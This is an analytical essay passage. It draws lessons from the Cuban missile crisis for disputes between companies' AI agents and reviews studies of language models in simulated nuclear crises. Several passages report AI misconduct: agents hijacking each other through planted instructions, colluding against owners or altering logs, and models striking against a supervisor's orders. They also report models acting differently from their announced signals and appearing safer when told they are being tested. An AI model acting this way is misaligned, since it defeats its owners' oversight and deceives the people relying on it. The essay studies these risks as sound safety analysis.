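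The port would also have to keep the log of what each agent did. Two navies could compare photographs, but a company could alter its own records, and an agent that had misbehaved might be able to alter them too.

A yearly review suited navies because their ships changed little between meetings, but an agent updated weekly could change 52 times between reviews. People can still discuss the rules once a year if every new version first goes through a fixed set of trial encounters. One trial might present the agent with a rival's unprotected account and check that the agent leaves it alone.

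### Whether agents should talk to each other directly

Letting the agents message each other directly would be much faster. Two agents retaliating against each other could do a lot of damage before a duty manager finished reading the first alert, but one could ask the other to stop within a fraction of a second.

But the agent may have caused the incident, and an agent that has broken into a rival's accounts can't be relied on to report how it happened. Letting the agents talk freely also carries other risks. Language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in text they are only supposed to read, so one agent could take control of the other through a message. The agents might also collude against their owners.

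A small set of fixed messages would keep most of the speed and avoid much of this risk. Like the navies' coded signals, each message could have a set meaning, such as "stop", "received" or "I am about to cancel these bookings". An ordinary program could check each message's format and reject any that didn't fit before it reached a language model, and both owners would get a copy of every message. The agents could then stop a dispute from getting worse while people explained what had happened and settled who owed what. Two colluding agents could still agree on a hidden meaning for an innocent signal, so someone should check the copies for odd patterns.

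### How a channel can be used to deceive

A trusted channel is useful for deceiving the other side. Before the Cuban crisis, the Soviet intelligence officer Georgi Bolshakov met regularly with Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, and passed on assurances that the Soviet Union was sending only defensive weapons to Cuba. He apparently believed them, because his superiors had not told him about the missiles. In December 1979 President Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, although Soviet troops had just killed its president.

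Digital signatures would not have exposed either lie. A signature proves who sent a message, but the sender may be lying or may have believed someone else's lie. An AI agent could likewise unknowingly mislead its rival if its owner had given it false information.

A company accused of sabotage would deny it whether or not it was guilty, so the victim would learn very little from a denial and more from evidence. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an intrusion was deliberate, and asks for records. An innocent company could supply convincing ones 90 percent of the time, and a guilty company could forge them 15 percent of the time. If convincing records arrive, the victim should lower its estimate to 4 percent, and if none arrive, it should raise it to 68 percent. The companies should therefore agree beforehand on which records to hand over. They also need to limit what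 those records reveal, or a company could provoke incidents to learn about its rival's systems. Triolo told VOA that the American-Chinese channel's survival may depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

A company or government that had ordered an attack could also blame an out-of-control AI agent and apologise. If an apology ended the matter, sabotage would go unpunished. The companies could prevent this by making the agent's owner pay for the damage whatever the cause, but then an owner whose agent really had escaped would be tempted not to report it.

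Owners should pay more for incidents they hide than for those they report. If the victim has a one-in-four chance of tracing an unreported intrusion to its source, the charge for hiding it must be more than four times the charge for reporting it. Otherwise an owner who thinks only about money has no reason to report it.

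## Ending a crisis by bargaining

Rivals who can communicate still have to find terms that both can accept. The United States and the Soviet Union found such terms during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, with no hotline and little trust. Historians have Kennedy's secret recordings of many of his meetings, his correspondence with Khrushchev, and the reports that Dobrynin sent to Moscow. From these sources, they can trace the choices made during the crisis and see how much happened that neither leader chose.

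### Why Kennedy chose a quarantine

On the morning of 16 October, Kennedy learned that a U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet medium-range missiles in Cuba. Time recounts that he met fourteen advisers that day, a group later known as the ExComm, and agreed that the United States would have to bomb the missiles and invade. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the record, October 16* reports that he was certain the United States should at least destroy all the missiles it knew about. Six days later he announced a naval blockade instead.

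One problem with an air strike was that it might leave some missiles intact. Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* summarises a briefing on 21 October by General Walter Sweeney, who would have directed the strike. He planned to send six aircraft against each of 32 to 36 launchers. He expected to miss some of the known missiles, and the known missiles were probably no more than 60 percent of those in Cuba. If 60 percent were known and the strike destroyed 90 percent of those, 46 percent of all the missiles would survive. A participant writing in Time's *Oct. 27, 1962* remembered Sweeney saying that "one or two or five" might be left, a much more optimistic estimate than the figures in the notes. Kennedy had turned to a blockade before this briefing, so it could only confirm his choice.

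On 19 October Kennedy had given a different reason, his worry about Berlin. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had agreed to recommend a massive air strike without warning, according to *Friday, October 19, 1962*, an annotated transcript of a White House recording. History News Network quotes Kennedy's reply that attacking Cuba would give the Soviet Union "a clear line to take Berlin", and that the European allies would blame the Americans for its loss.

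McNamara made the case for a blockade the next day. JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026) lists his arguments, including that a blockade would upset allies least and avoid a sudden move that might provoke a Soviet response and lead to general war. He admitted that it would cause serious political trouble at home. Kennedy pointed out that Soviet crews would get more missiles ready while the navy waited.

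The blockade could keep new missiles out of Cuba but could not remove those already there. Its main advantage was that Kennedy could lift it, or follow it with an air strike, whereas he could not undo an air strike that had killed Soviet soldiers. He called it a "quarantine" because a blockade is legally an act of war. Soviet ships carrying weapons turned back, but earlier than American officials believed. The journalist Michael Dobbs found in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008) that the freighter *Kimovsk*, which had supposedly stopped at the last moment, had turned around a day earlier and was hundreds of miles away.

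### Two letters and a lost plane

Khrushchev's letter of 26 October was long and emotional. He compared the crisis to a knot that would tighten as the two leaders pulled on the rope, until neither could untie it. If the United States promised not to invade Cuba and recalled its fleet, he wrote, "this would immediately change everything." Khrushchev offered to send no more weapons and suggested that Soviet specialists would no longer need to be in Cuba, but the embassy's translation, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), contains no offer to remove the missiles.

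A second letter became public the next morning, before Kennedy had answered the first. *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962* does offer to remove the missiles from Cuba, but only if the United States also removes its own from Turkey. It proposes that the United Nations inspect Cuba and Turkey and that everything be finished within a month. Khrushchev was now demanding more than in the first letter, but his offer was also much clearer.

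In *"One Hell of a Gamble"* (1997), Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali used Soviet archives to explain the change. By 25 October, Khrushchev had decided he would have to give up the missiles. Two days later, he thought an American attack less likely and saw a chance to get more in return for them.

Around midday on 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without asking Moscow for permission, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy and his advisers had earlier planned to answer such a loss by bombing the missile site responsible, but Kennedy put off the strike. He therefore avoided punishing Khrushchev for an attack Khrushchev had not ordered, though Kennedy could not have known that.

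History News Network describes the traditional story, in which Robert Kennedy then suggested accepting the first letter and ignoring the second. *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962) did roughly this. It first required work on the missile bases to stop, under United Nations arrangements. The United States would then end the quarantine and promise not to invade Cuba. But the recordings contradict the idea that President Kennedy hoped to avoid the question of Turkey. He repeatedly told his advisers that most people would think the trade fair, and that it would be hard to justify a war to avoid it.

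### The secret concession

That evening Kennedy sent his brother Robert to see Dobrynin. In *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962), Dobrynin reported that Robert Kennedy was more upset than he had ever seen him. Kennedy warned him that if American planes began returning fire over Cuba, they would start a chain reaction that would be very hard to stop, and that some generals were "itching for a fight". He asked for an answer the next day but called this a request, not an ultimatum.

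When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Robert Kennedy said that the president could remove the missiles in four or five months but could say nothing about it in public. NATO had decided to place the missiles there, and giving them up under pressure would divide the alliance. Only two or three other people in Washington knew of the offer.

Khrushchev accepted on 28 October, in the radio broadcast described earlier. Kennedy replied the same day, before the official text had arrived, as he noted in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962). Khrushchev then tried to get the Turkish promise in writing by sending a confidential letter that mentioned it. Robert Kennedy returned the letter on 30 October. According to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), he said such a document might one day become public and do "irreparable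 harm" to his political career.

So Robert Kennedy offered only his word, but he had some evidence that the promise would be kept. Earlier that year his brother had orally promised Khrushchev that he would withdraw some American troops from Thailand, and had done so. Robert Kennedy also named two officials who could confirm the new promise. The United States quietly removed the missiles from Turkey in the spring of 1963, as Atomic Archive's *Documents of the Cuban Missile Crisis* notes.

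American officials kept the deal secret for years. Theodore Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, *Thirteen Days* (1969), admitted in 1989 that he had removed the explicit deal from it. Because of this secrecy, many people believed that Khrushchev had simply backed down when the United States stood firm. Anyone who took the crisis as a model would have copied the threat without the concession.

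The promise not to invade Cuba was loose too. A later American memorandum, published by the Office of the Historian, calls it implicit and "never formally buttoned down". Both sides still kept to the bargain, probably because each could easily see whether the other was doing so.

### What the leaders did not know or control

According to Arms Control Wonk (2010), American intelligence did not know that nuclear warheads had reached Cuba when Kennedy was considering an attack. About a hundred were for shorter-range tactical weapons, meant for use against an invading army or fleet. The island also held about 42,000 Soviet troops, roughly four times the American estimate. Moscow had forbidden its commander to use nuclear weapons without permission, but probably nothing physical would have stopped officers under attack from using them. Americans learned most of this only around 1992.

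Khrushchev had less control than he claimed. His second letter assured Kennedy that the missiles could not be used by accident because Soviet officers controlled them. Within hours, other Soviet officers in Cuba had shot down the U-2 on their own initiative. That same day, an American U-2 pilot got lost on a flight from Alaska and flew over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters chased him, and the American fighters that took off to protect him carried nuclear missiles.

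The submarine B-59 posed another danger because it carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. On 27 October American destroyers dropped practice depth charges the size of hand grenades to signal it to surface. Washington had told Moscow what the signals meant, but the submarine captains said they never got the message, according to the National Security Archive (2012). In *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, an intelligence officer aboard describes temperatures above 45°C and officers fainting one after another.

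Orlov wrote that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that war might already have begun and ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky then calmed down, consulted the brigade's chief of staff, Vasily Arkhipov, and another officer, and surfaced. But Burr and Blanton (2002) report in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the other submarine commanders do not believe Savitsky gave such an order.

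One of those commanders, Ryurik Ketov, told the National Security Archive a different version in 2012. He said Savitsky gave the order after surfacing, when low-flying American planes shone searchlights and fired their guns nearby. Savitsky called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back before the order reached the torpedo officer. Ketov was on another submarine and did not witness the incident. Arkhipov was there, but in his only public account he avoided discussing the nuclear weapon and his own part in the incident. Peace News argues that both versions could be true, with one order given under water and another on the surface.

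Witnesses also disagree about whether Savitsky could have fired without permission. In the popular version, retold in National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016), three officers had to consent and Arkhipov refused. *Cuban Missile Crisis* (Stricker, 2023) quotes Ketov recalling that an admiral told the captains to fire if an attack made a hole in the hull. Southeast Missourian's *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis* cites a Russian book according to which only the defence minister could authorise firing. The formal vote is the weakest part of the story. There is better evidence that a frightened captain wanted the torpedo ready, but it does not show how close he came to firing it.

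Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev controlled Fidel Castro. On the night of 26 October, Castro urged Khrushchev to strike the United States with nuclear weapons if it invaded Cuba. The American government tried to reach Castro through Brazil, as Unredacted's *RFK Papers Unveil Original Draft Cable Showing Kennedy's Secret Approach to Castro* (2012) describes, but Khrushchev settled before the effort produced any result.

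Castro had no say in the settlement. He responded with five demands, including the return of the American naval base at Guantánamo, and refused to admit inspectors, so Soviet crews had to uncover the missiles on the decks of departing ships for Americans to count at sea. Zubok (1995), in *Dismayed by the Actions of the Soviet Union*, studies the talks that Anastas Mikoyan, a senior Soviet official, held with Cuba's angry leaders in Havana that November. Kennedy lifted the quarantine only on 20 November, after Khrushchev had also agreed to remove his bombers.

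### A threat that leaves something to chance

Brinkmanship relies on what Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance". He compared it to two climbers roped together near a cliff. One cannot credibly threaten to jump, since he would die too, but he can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where either might slip. The quarantine of Cuba worked partly in this way, because each day that ships, planes and submarines met at close range risked an incident that neither leader wanted.

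The political scientist Robert Powell developed the idea mathematically in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990). In his model of brinkmanship, two states take turns choosing whether to give way or raise the risk of disaster a little. Each knows the greatest risk it will accept, which Powell calls its resolve, but not the other's. If both knew, the less resolute state would give way at once. Because they do not, each can gain by appearing more resolute than it is, and the more resolute state does not always win.

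Suppose giving way costs a player 10, winning gains it 10 and disaster costs it 1,000. In each round the opponent gives way with a probability of 30 percent. If the opponent holds out, there is a probability *r* of disaster, and if none occurs, the player gives way. Its expected payoff from pressing on for this one round is

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × [−1,000*r* − 10(1 − *r*)] = −4 − 693*r*

Giving way immediately is worth −10, so pressing on is better if *r* is less than 6/693, or about 0.9 percent.

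If the risk of disaster is 0.8 percent per round, pressing on for one round is worth about −9.5, slightly better than the −10 from giving way. As long as nothing changes, the same calculation favours pressing on in every later round. But if neither side gives way for thirteen rounds, the total risk of disaster is about 10 percent (1 − 0.992¹³). A 10 percent chance of losing 1,000 is far worse than the loss of 10 that the player was trying to avoid.

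An opponent with a 30 percent chance of giving way in each round would hold out for thirteen rounds only about once in a hundred contests, so a player that reaches the thirteenth round should suspect that its estimate was wrong. Suppose half of all opponents have a 60 percent chance of giving way in each round and the other half never give way, which also averages 30 percent in the first round. After the opponent has held out once, the chance that it will give way in the next round falls to 17 percent, and the highest acceptable risk falls to about 0.4 percent. A player facing a risk of 0.8 percent should therefore press on once and then stop.

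The model also makes Kennedy's actions hard to justify given his own estimate of the danger. The Belfer Center's *Plokhy's New Cuban Missile Crisis Book Offers Glimpse Into the Minds* quotes him as putting the chance of nuclear war at "between one out of three and even". Even a player certain to win if disaster did not occur should accept a one-in-three chance of disaster only if the loss from it would be less than 50, five times the loss from backing down. Kennedy surely thought nuclear war was worse than that. Either he thought the risk was lower when he took it, or he took a risk that no plausible gain could justify.

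### Skill and luck in the settlement

Those who credit skill can point to specific choices. Kennedy abandoned his first idea during the six days before his announcement. He did not retaliate for the lost U-2, and he gave Khrushchev something valuable in return for removing the missiles. Former Secretary of State Dean Rusk revealed in 1987 that Kennedy had also prepared a way for the United Nations to propose the Turkish trade publicly if the private offer failed. Khrushchev accepted a settlement even though keeping half of his gains secret made him look beaten.

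According to an essay from George Mason University, both leaders wanted to avoid war, but luck was the "indispensable ingredient". Arkhipov happened to be aboard B-59 rather than another submarine. The lost U-2 pilot got home. Kennedy didn't know that the defenders had nuclear weapons when he chose not to invade, so he avoided that danger partly by accident.

Both views can be right. Skilful bargaining shortened the crisis and so reduced the number of chances for an accident, but it could not control how each of those chances turned out. Better preparation might have done more to prevent an accident. If the surfacing signals had reached B-59, Savitsky would have had much less reason to think he was under attack. The crisis is good evidence that concessions and restraint help, but it gives little support to the idea that a government can raise the risk of war and stay in control of it.

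### Settling a dispute between AI agents

Brinkmanship is more dangerous for AI agents because rounds can pass quickly. Suppose the two shipping companies' agents are arguing over a berth, and each round of threats carries a 0.8 percent risk that both companies' schedules will collapse. At ten rounds a second, the total risk would reach 55 percent in ten seconds. Each company should therefore limit the risk its agent can run in a whole dispute instead of in each round. A limit of 2 percent would allow two rounds before the agent had to stop and ask its owner.

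Agents can also be given time to reconsider, but time alone may not help. Kennedy turned away from bombing as he considered how the Soviet Union might respond in Berlin. An agent that repeats the same calculation a thousand times will probably reach the same answer. The delay should be long enough for the agent to get new information or for a person to review its plan. It should also not favour either side. Kennedy wanted work on the missile sites to stop first because otherwise each day of talks would have brought the missiles closer to being ready. Similarly, the port could keep the disputed berth empty, or lend it to a third company, until the talks end.

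Saving face can matter even for a program, because giving way can damage its owner. Other companies may read the record and conclude that the agent gives in under pressure. Suppose a settlement offers the player in the earlier example a public reason for giving way, which reduces the loss from 10 to 4. The highest risk it will accept in a round then falls from about 0.9 to 0.6 percent, so it gives way sooner. The port could provide such a reason by proposing the compromise itself, much as Kennedy planned to have the United Nations do. Each agent would then be accepting the port's proposal rather than its rival's demand.

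Agents will find it harder to make a secret concession if outsiders can read everything they agree. Suppose company B can end the dispute by giving its rival, A, a berth at another port in four months. The berth is worth $30,000 to B, and ending the dispute is worth $60,000. But if B's other rivals heard about the concession, they would demand similar favours costing a further $100,000. With a 10 percent chance of a leak, the concession costs B $40,000 on average, so B should make it. If the agreement were public, the concession would cost $130,000, and B would refuse.

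However, openness would make B's promise easier to trust. Suppose A loses $20,000 by dropping its claim now and gains $30,000 if it later receives the other berth. A should agree only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to keep its promise. Robert Kennedy had only his brother's record to offer, because a written promise could have leaked. B's agent could instead give the port a short program that transfers the berth on the agreed date, and A's agent could read it before agreeing.

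The companies could get most of both benefits by letting only A, B and the port see the program. The port could publish only the program's hash, to guard against tampering without revealing the terms. The terms could still leak. Both owners must also see the whole agreement, since an agent that can make concessions its owner doesn't know about can give away far more than a berth. And if a company trains new agents on records of past disputes, it should include the private terms. Otherwise the new agents might conclude, as readers of the public story of Cuba did, that the other side gave way because of pressure alone.

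A settlement also does little good if some agents keep fighting. If a company runs 700 agents and an order to stop has an independent 99 percent chance of reaching each one, the chance that it reaches them all is less than one in a thousand. Telling the owner doesn't ensure that its agents get the message, as the surfacing signals sent to Moscow showed. Each agent should confirm that it has received the order, and the port should suspend the permissions of any that doesn't. This must happen before the truce begins, so that neither company mistakes a leftover attack for bad faith.

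The two companies may also need permission from someone who took no part in the talks. If the berth that B promised is at a third company's terminal, that company could block the transfer, as Castro blocked the inspections. The agents should list everyone whose permission their agreement needs and ask them before it takes effect. Where a third company might refuse, they can choose terms that don't depend on it. B could pay A $30,000 instead, as the Americans counted missiles at sea, where they didn't need Castro's permission.

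## Testing how AI models behave in a crisis

Deterrence theory predicts that an AI model should attack less often when retaliation is more likely and more damaging. Researchers can test this by putting a language model in charge of an imaginary country and repeating the same crisis hundreds of times, which nobody can do with governments. The results are good evidence of how the model behaves under the rules of that game, but weaker evidence of how it would behave with real accounts and real money.

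### Early war games

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play eight countries in a simulated world. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the games started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and in no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only one not further trained on human ratings of its answers, escalated most. Fujimoto and Benz add that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. They also describe a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 later models and found cases of models launching nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

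Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared the choices of language models and national security experts in a game simulating a crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and that changes to the scenario altered the models' choices.

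Kenneth Payne of King's College London then found almost the opposite. In the three English-language crisis scenarios of *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models chose to escalate in only one of more than 700 decisions. Payne suggested that words such as "diplomacy" and "border dispute" prompted them to act like responsible governments. Six months later he published a study in which models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, so the results depend heavily on how the researcher sets up the test.

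### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

In the later study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

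In every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then announced an intention, called a signal, and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both models moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's choice before making its own.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and population centres. Payne gave each action a score between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores. A side won outright if its lead in territory became large enough. Otherwise, the side ahead when time ran out won.

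Payne also included accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. The nuclear level began with announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The game revealed the accident only to the model whose action it had replaced.

### Whether threats worked

Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions. For actions at or above a limited nuclear strike, which Payne calls the tactical threshold, he reports a de-escalation rate of 18 percent in the main text but 14 percent, or 4 of 28 cases, in an appendix. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 4 to 33 percent. The models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents de-escalated after 27 percent of them.

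Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred, but these figures do not establish that. He counted an explicit threat as a failure if the opponent escalated or held steady, yet a deterrent threat can succeed when the opponent holds steady. His measure is closer to a test of compellence, or whether a threat makes the opponent back down. The 25 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated after milder actions. If they did so 10 percent of the time, nuclear threats helped, but if they did so 40 percent of the time, nuclear threats made matters worse.

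When the models de-escalated, they used less force but made no concessions. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action the models chose was a return to the positions held before the crisis, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices.

The models also differed in how reliable their signals were. Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had announced nearly three-quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude was reliable when the stakes were low, but in the middle range of the ladder, around the first nuclear steps, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. Its opponents had a record of its recent signals and actions but did not adjust to them. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 signaled and showed restraint so consistently that its reputation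 for keeping its word did not deter opponents from pushing it.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The game prompted models to consider telling their opponent that an escalation had been unintended, but none did. Some treated looking reckless as a possible advantage, and opponents generally read accidents as deliberate. This is a reason for the two shipping companies to rely on the port's log, rather than the agents, to learn when something has gone wrong.

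### How often the models used nuclear weapons

Published accounts of nuclear use in the study seem to disagree. The paper gives separate rates for each model:

| Model | Crossed the tactical threshold | Reached full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

King's College London's summary of the study, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the 95 percent figure for two different things. In the headline, it is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, meaning nuclear threats and preparations. Further down, the summary quotes Payne as saying that 95 percent of games included tactical nuclear use.

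All of these figures can be right. Each model played a side 14 times, counting both sides of the game against a copy of itself. The rates in the table mean that Claude crossed the tactical threshold 12 times, Gemini 11 and GPT-5.2 nine, for a total of 32 out of 42. The 95 percent is the share of games in which at least one side crossed it, which is 20 out of 21. Both sides must therefore have crossed it in 12 games and only one side in eight.

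But these counts overstate how often the models decided to use nuclear weapons. The tactical threshold covers a limited strike and everything above it on Payne's ladder, including two actions that are only threats, such as targeting major cities and demanding surrender. The counts also include accidents. GPT-5.2 reached full strategic war twice, both times because an accident escalated the action it had chosen. One accident moved a final nuclear warning up one step, and the other moved a campaign of several tactical strikes up three.

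Accidents therefore caused two of the three full nuclear wars. Gemini chose the third deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which its intelligence agencies reported that the enemy was about to strike.

### What a deadline changed

Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. It crossed the tactical threshold all eight times it played with a deadline, but only once in six without one, counting both sides of a game it played against itself. If deadlines made no difference to whether it crossed, a split this uneven would occur only about three times in a thousand.

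Claude's results moved the other way, from six wins in six games to two in six, although its average level of force barely changed. It kept predicting that GPT-5.2 would show restraint. In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 and wrote that its opponent's resolve "may be cracking", but GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

The change in GPT-5.2 is therefore probably not due to chance, but the deadline may not have caused it, because Payne used different stories for the two kinds of game. The games without deadlines were about keeping allies and about rising and declining powers. In one deadline scenario, the players read that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they read that defeat would destroy their government and that "all options must be considered". Statements like these might make almost any player more willing to use nuclear weapons.

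Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the language about survival. However, GPT-5.2 also crossed the threshold in a story about a race for mineral rights, which had no such language. That suggests the deadline did matter. Playing the same story with and without a deadline would show whether it did.

### Whether the rules made the models aggressive

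GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn of the race for minerals. It reasoned that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat", ordered a limited strike and won. The strike was a sensible move under Payne's rules.

Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, and a player facing defeat on its last turn can take a gamble with a 75 percent chance of winning and a 25 percent chance of all-out nuclear war. If nuclear war counts as an ordinary loss, the gamble is worth 0.75 and accepting defeat is worth 0. If nuclear war is worth −20, the gamble is worth −4.25 (0.75 − 0.25 × 20), and accepting defeat is much better. In Payne's game, nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but the side with more territory still won.

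The rules may also explain much of the models' refusal to make concessions. Every gain for one side was a loss for the other, so a model that withdrew would lose ground and get nothing in return. Kennedy and Khrushchev could each give up missiles and both be better off, but Payne's models had no way to make such a trade.

The accident rule also favored escalation. Accidents in the game could only make an action more forceful, whereas a real accident can leave a weapon unfired. An accident that raised an action by a single step could turn a nuclear threat into a nuclear strike.

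Payne lists other limits. He says 21 games are enough to reveal major patterns but not to give statistical confidence in every finding, that he tried only a few scenarios, and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested. He suspects that training on human ratings explains GPT-5.2's usual restraint, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. He told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos". He is concerned about models that advise the people who make decisions about nuclear weapons.

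No people played the game either, so nobody knows whether human players under the same rules would have been more restrained. Panda and Reddie (2026), two specialists in nuclear wargaming, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models provide data about language models, not about human behaviour in war. They also suggest that the models might escalate because they learned a distorted picture from their training texts. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about backing down, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. This is plausible but cannot be the whole explanation, because models trained on similar texts almost never escalated in Payne's 2025 study.

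### The same question asked five times

Jensen and colleagues gave up the back-and-forth of a game to collect many more answers. Their benchmark, published in August 2026, has 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. The researchers put different real countries in the decision-maker's role, varied some of the wording, and gave every version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

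Half of the scenarios concerned escalation. In these, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use either conventional or nuclear force. The Chinese model ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8 percent of its answers, and GLM, also Chinese, most often, in 23 percent. Almost all of the nuclear choices were threats, and every model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2 percent of its answers.

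This is far below the rates in Payne's study, partly because a long game gives a model many more chances to use a nuclear weapon. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 48 percent of games would include it. That is about half of Payne's 95 percent. His scoring, the accidents and the models' reactions to each other probably explain much of the remaining gap.

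The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency did not guarantee restraint. Unstable answers are a problem for deterrence because a rival that sees an agent respond only once cannot learn much about what will deter it.

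The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on the wording. On average, they chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike increased a model's rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between countries a bias, because some countries threaten nuclear use earlier than others.

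The researchers also tested whether the fixed list of answers had distorted the results. In the arms control scenarios, where models could only cooperate or refuse, GLM and Gemini refused about 70 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated a small sample with "none of the above" as an extra choice, the eight models chose it in 14 of 24 answers. In all 14, they proposed cooperating on certain conditions, so a test without a compromise option can make a model appear less willing to cooperate than it is.

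### How wording and language change the result

Touchent (2026) found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* that the language of a prompt can matter a great deal. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed country on the last round of a contest with a non-nuclear country that could not retaliate. The prompt said the leadership expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each version 30 times.

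When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, the rate was 93 percent in English and 17 percent in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese when it was winning, but in French it launched every time. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

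The language the model reasoned in seems to matter more than the language of the prompt. With an English prompt and a winning position, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims. That would fit the moral language in the model's Japanese reasoning, but the experiment did not test this explanation. It also measured restraint rather than deterrence, because the target could not retaliate.

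*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that all eight models tested in a game about control of Greenland escalated more when the instructions framed the scenario around coercion. In one case, Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, reached the highest escalation score with few detected lies. A monitor that checked only for deception would probably have missed the escalation.

Newer models have replaced the ones Payne tested. Chupilkin (2026) examined 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how willing it was to start a war to change another government's policy. Half of the prompts included an extra sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values. That sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell.

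The sentence also changed which factor most affected the models' ratings. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. These results show that a model may look much safer when it is told somebody is checking. They do not show whether newer models respond to threats differently from older ones, because the tests were single questions with no opponent.

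### Designing a better test

A test of deterrence should change the threat and keep everything else the same. Suppose one shipping company's agent can gain $30,000 by locking its rival out of the port's booking system, but would lose $200,000 if the rival managed to retaliate. The lockout pays on average only if the chance of retaliation is below 15 percent. The companies could run the same dispute at several probabilities of retaliation and compare the agent's behaviour with three simple patterns.

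| Chance of retaliation | Average result of attacking | Agent that threats deter | Agent that ignores threats | Agent that never attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +$30,000 | Attacks | Attacks | Holds back |
| 10% | +$10,000 | Attacks | Attacks | Holds back |
| 20% | −$10,000 | Holds back | Attacks | Holds back |
| 50% | −$70,000 | Holds back | Attacks | Holds back |

A test of only one row cannot distinguish all three agents. Touchent's experiment corresponds to the top row. An agent that never attacks is restrained by something other than the threat, and a change of wording or language might remove that restraint. The companies should therefore repeat the test with different wording, and with and without a deadline. The surveys on automated threats described earlier used the same method of changing one feature at a time.

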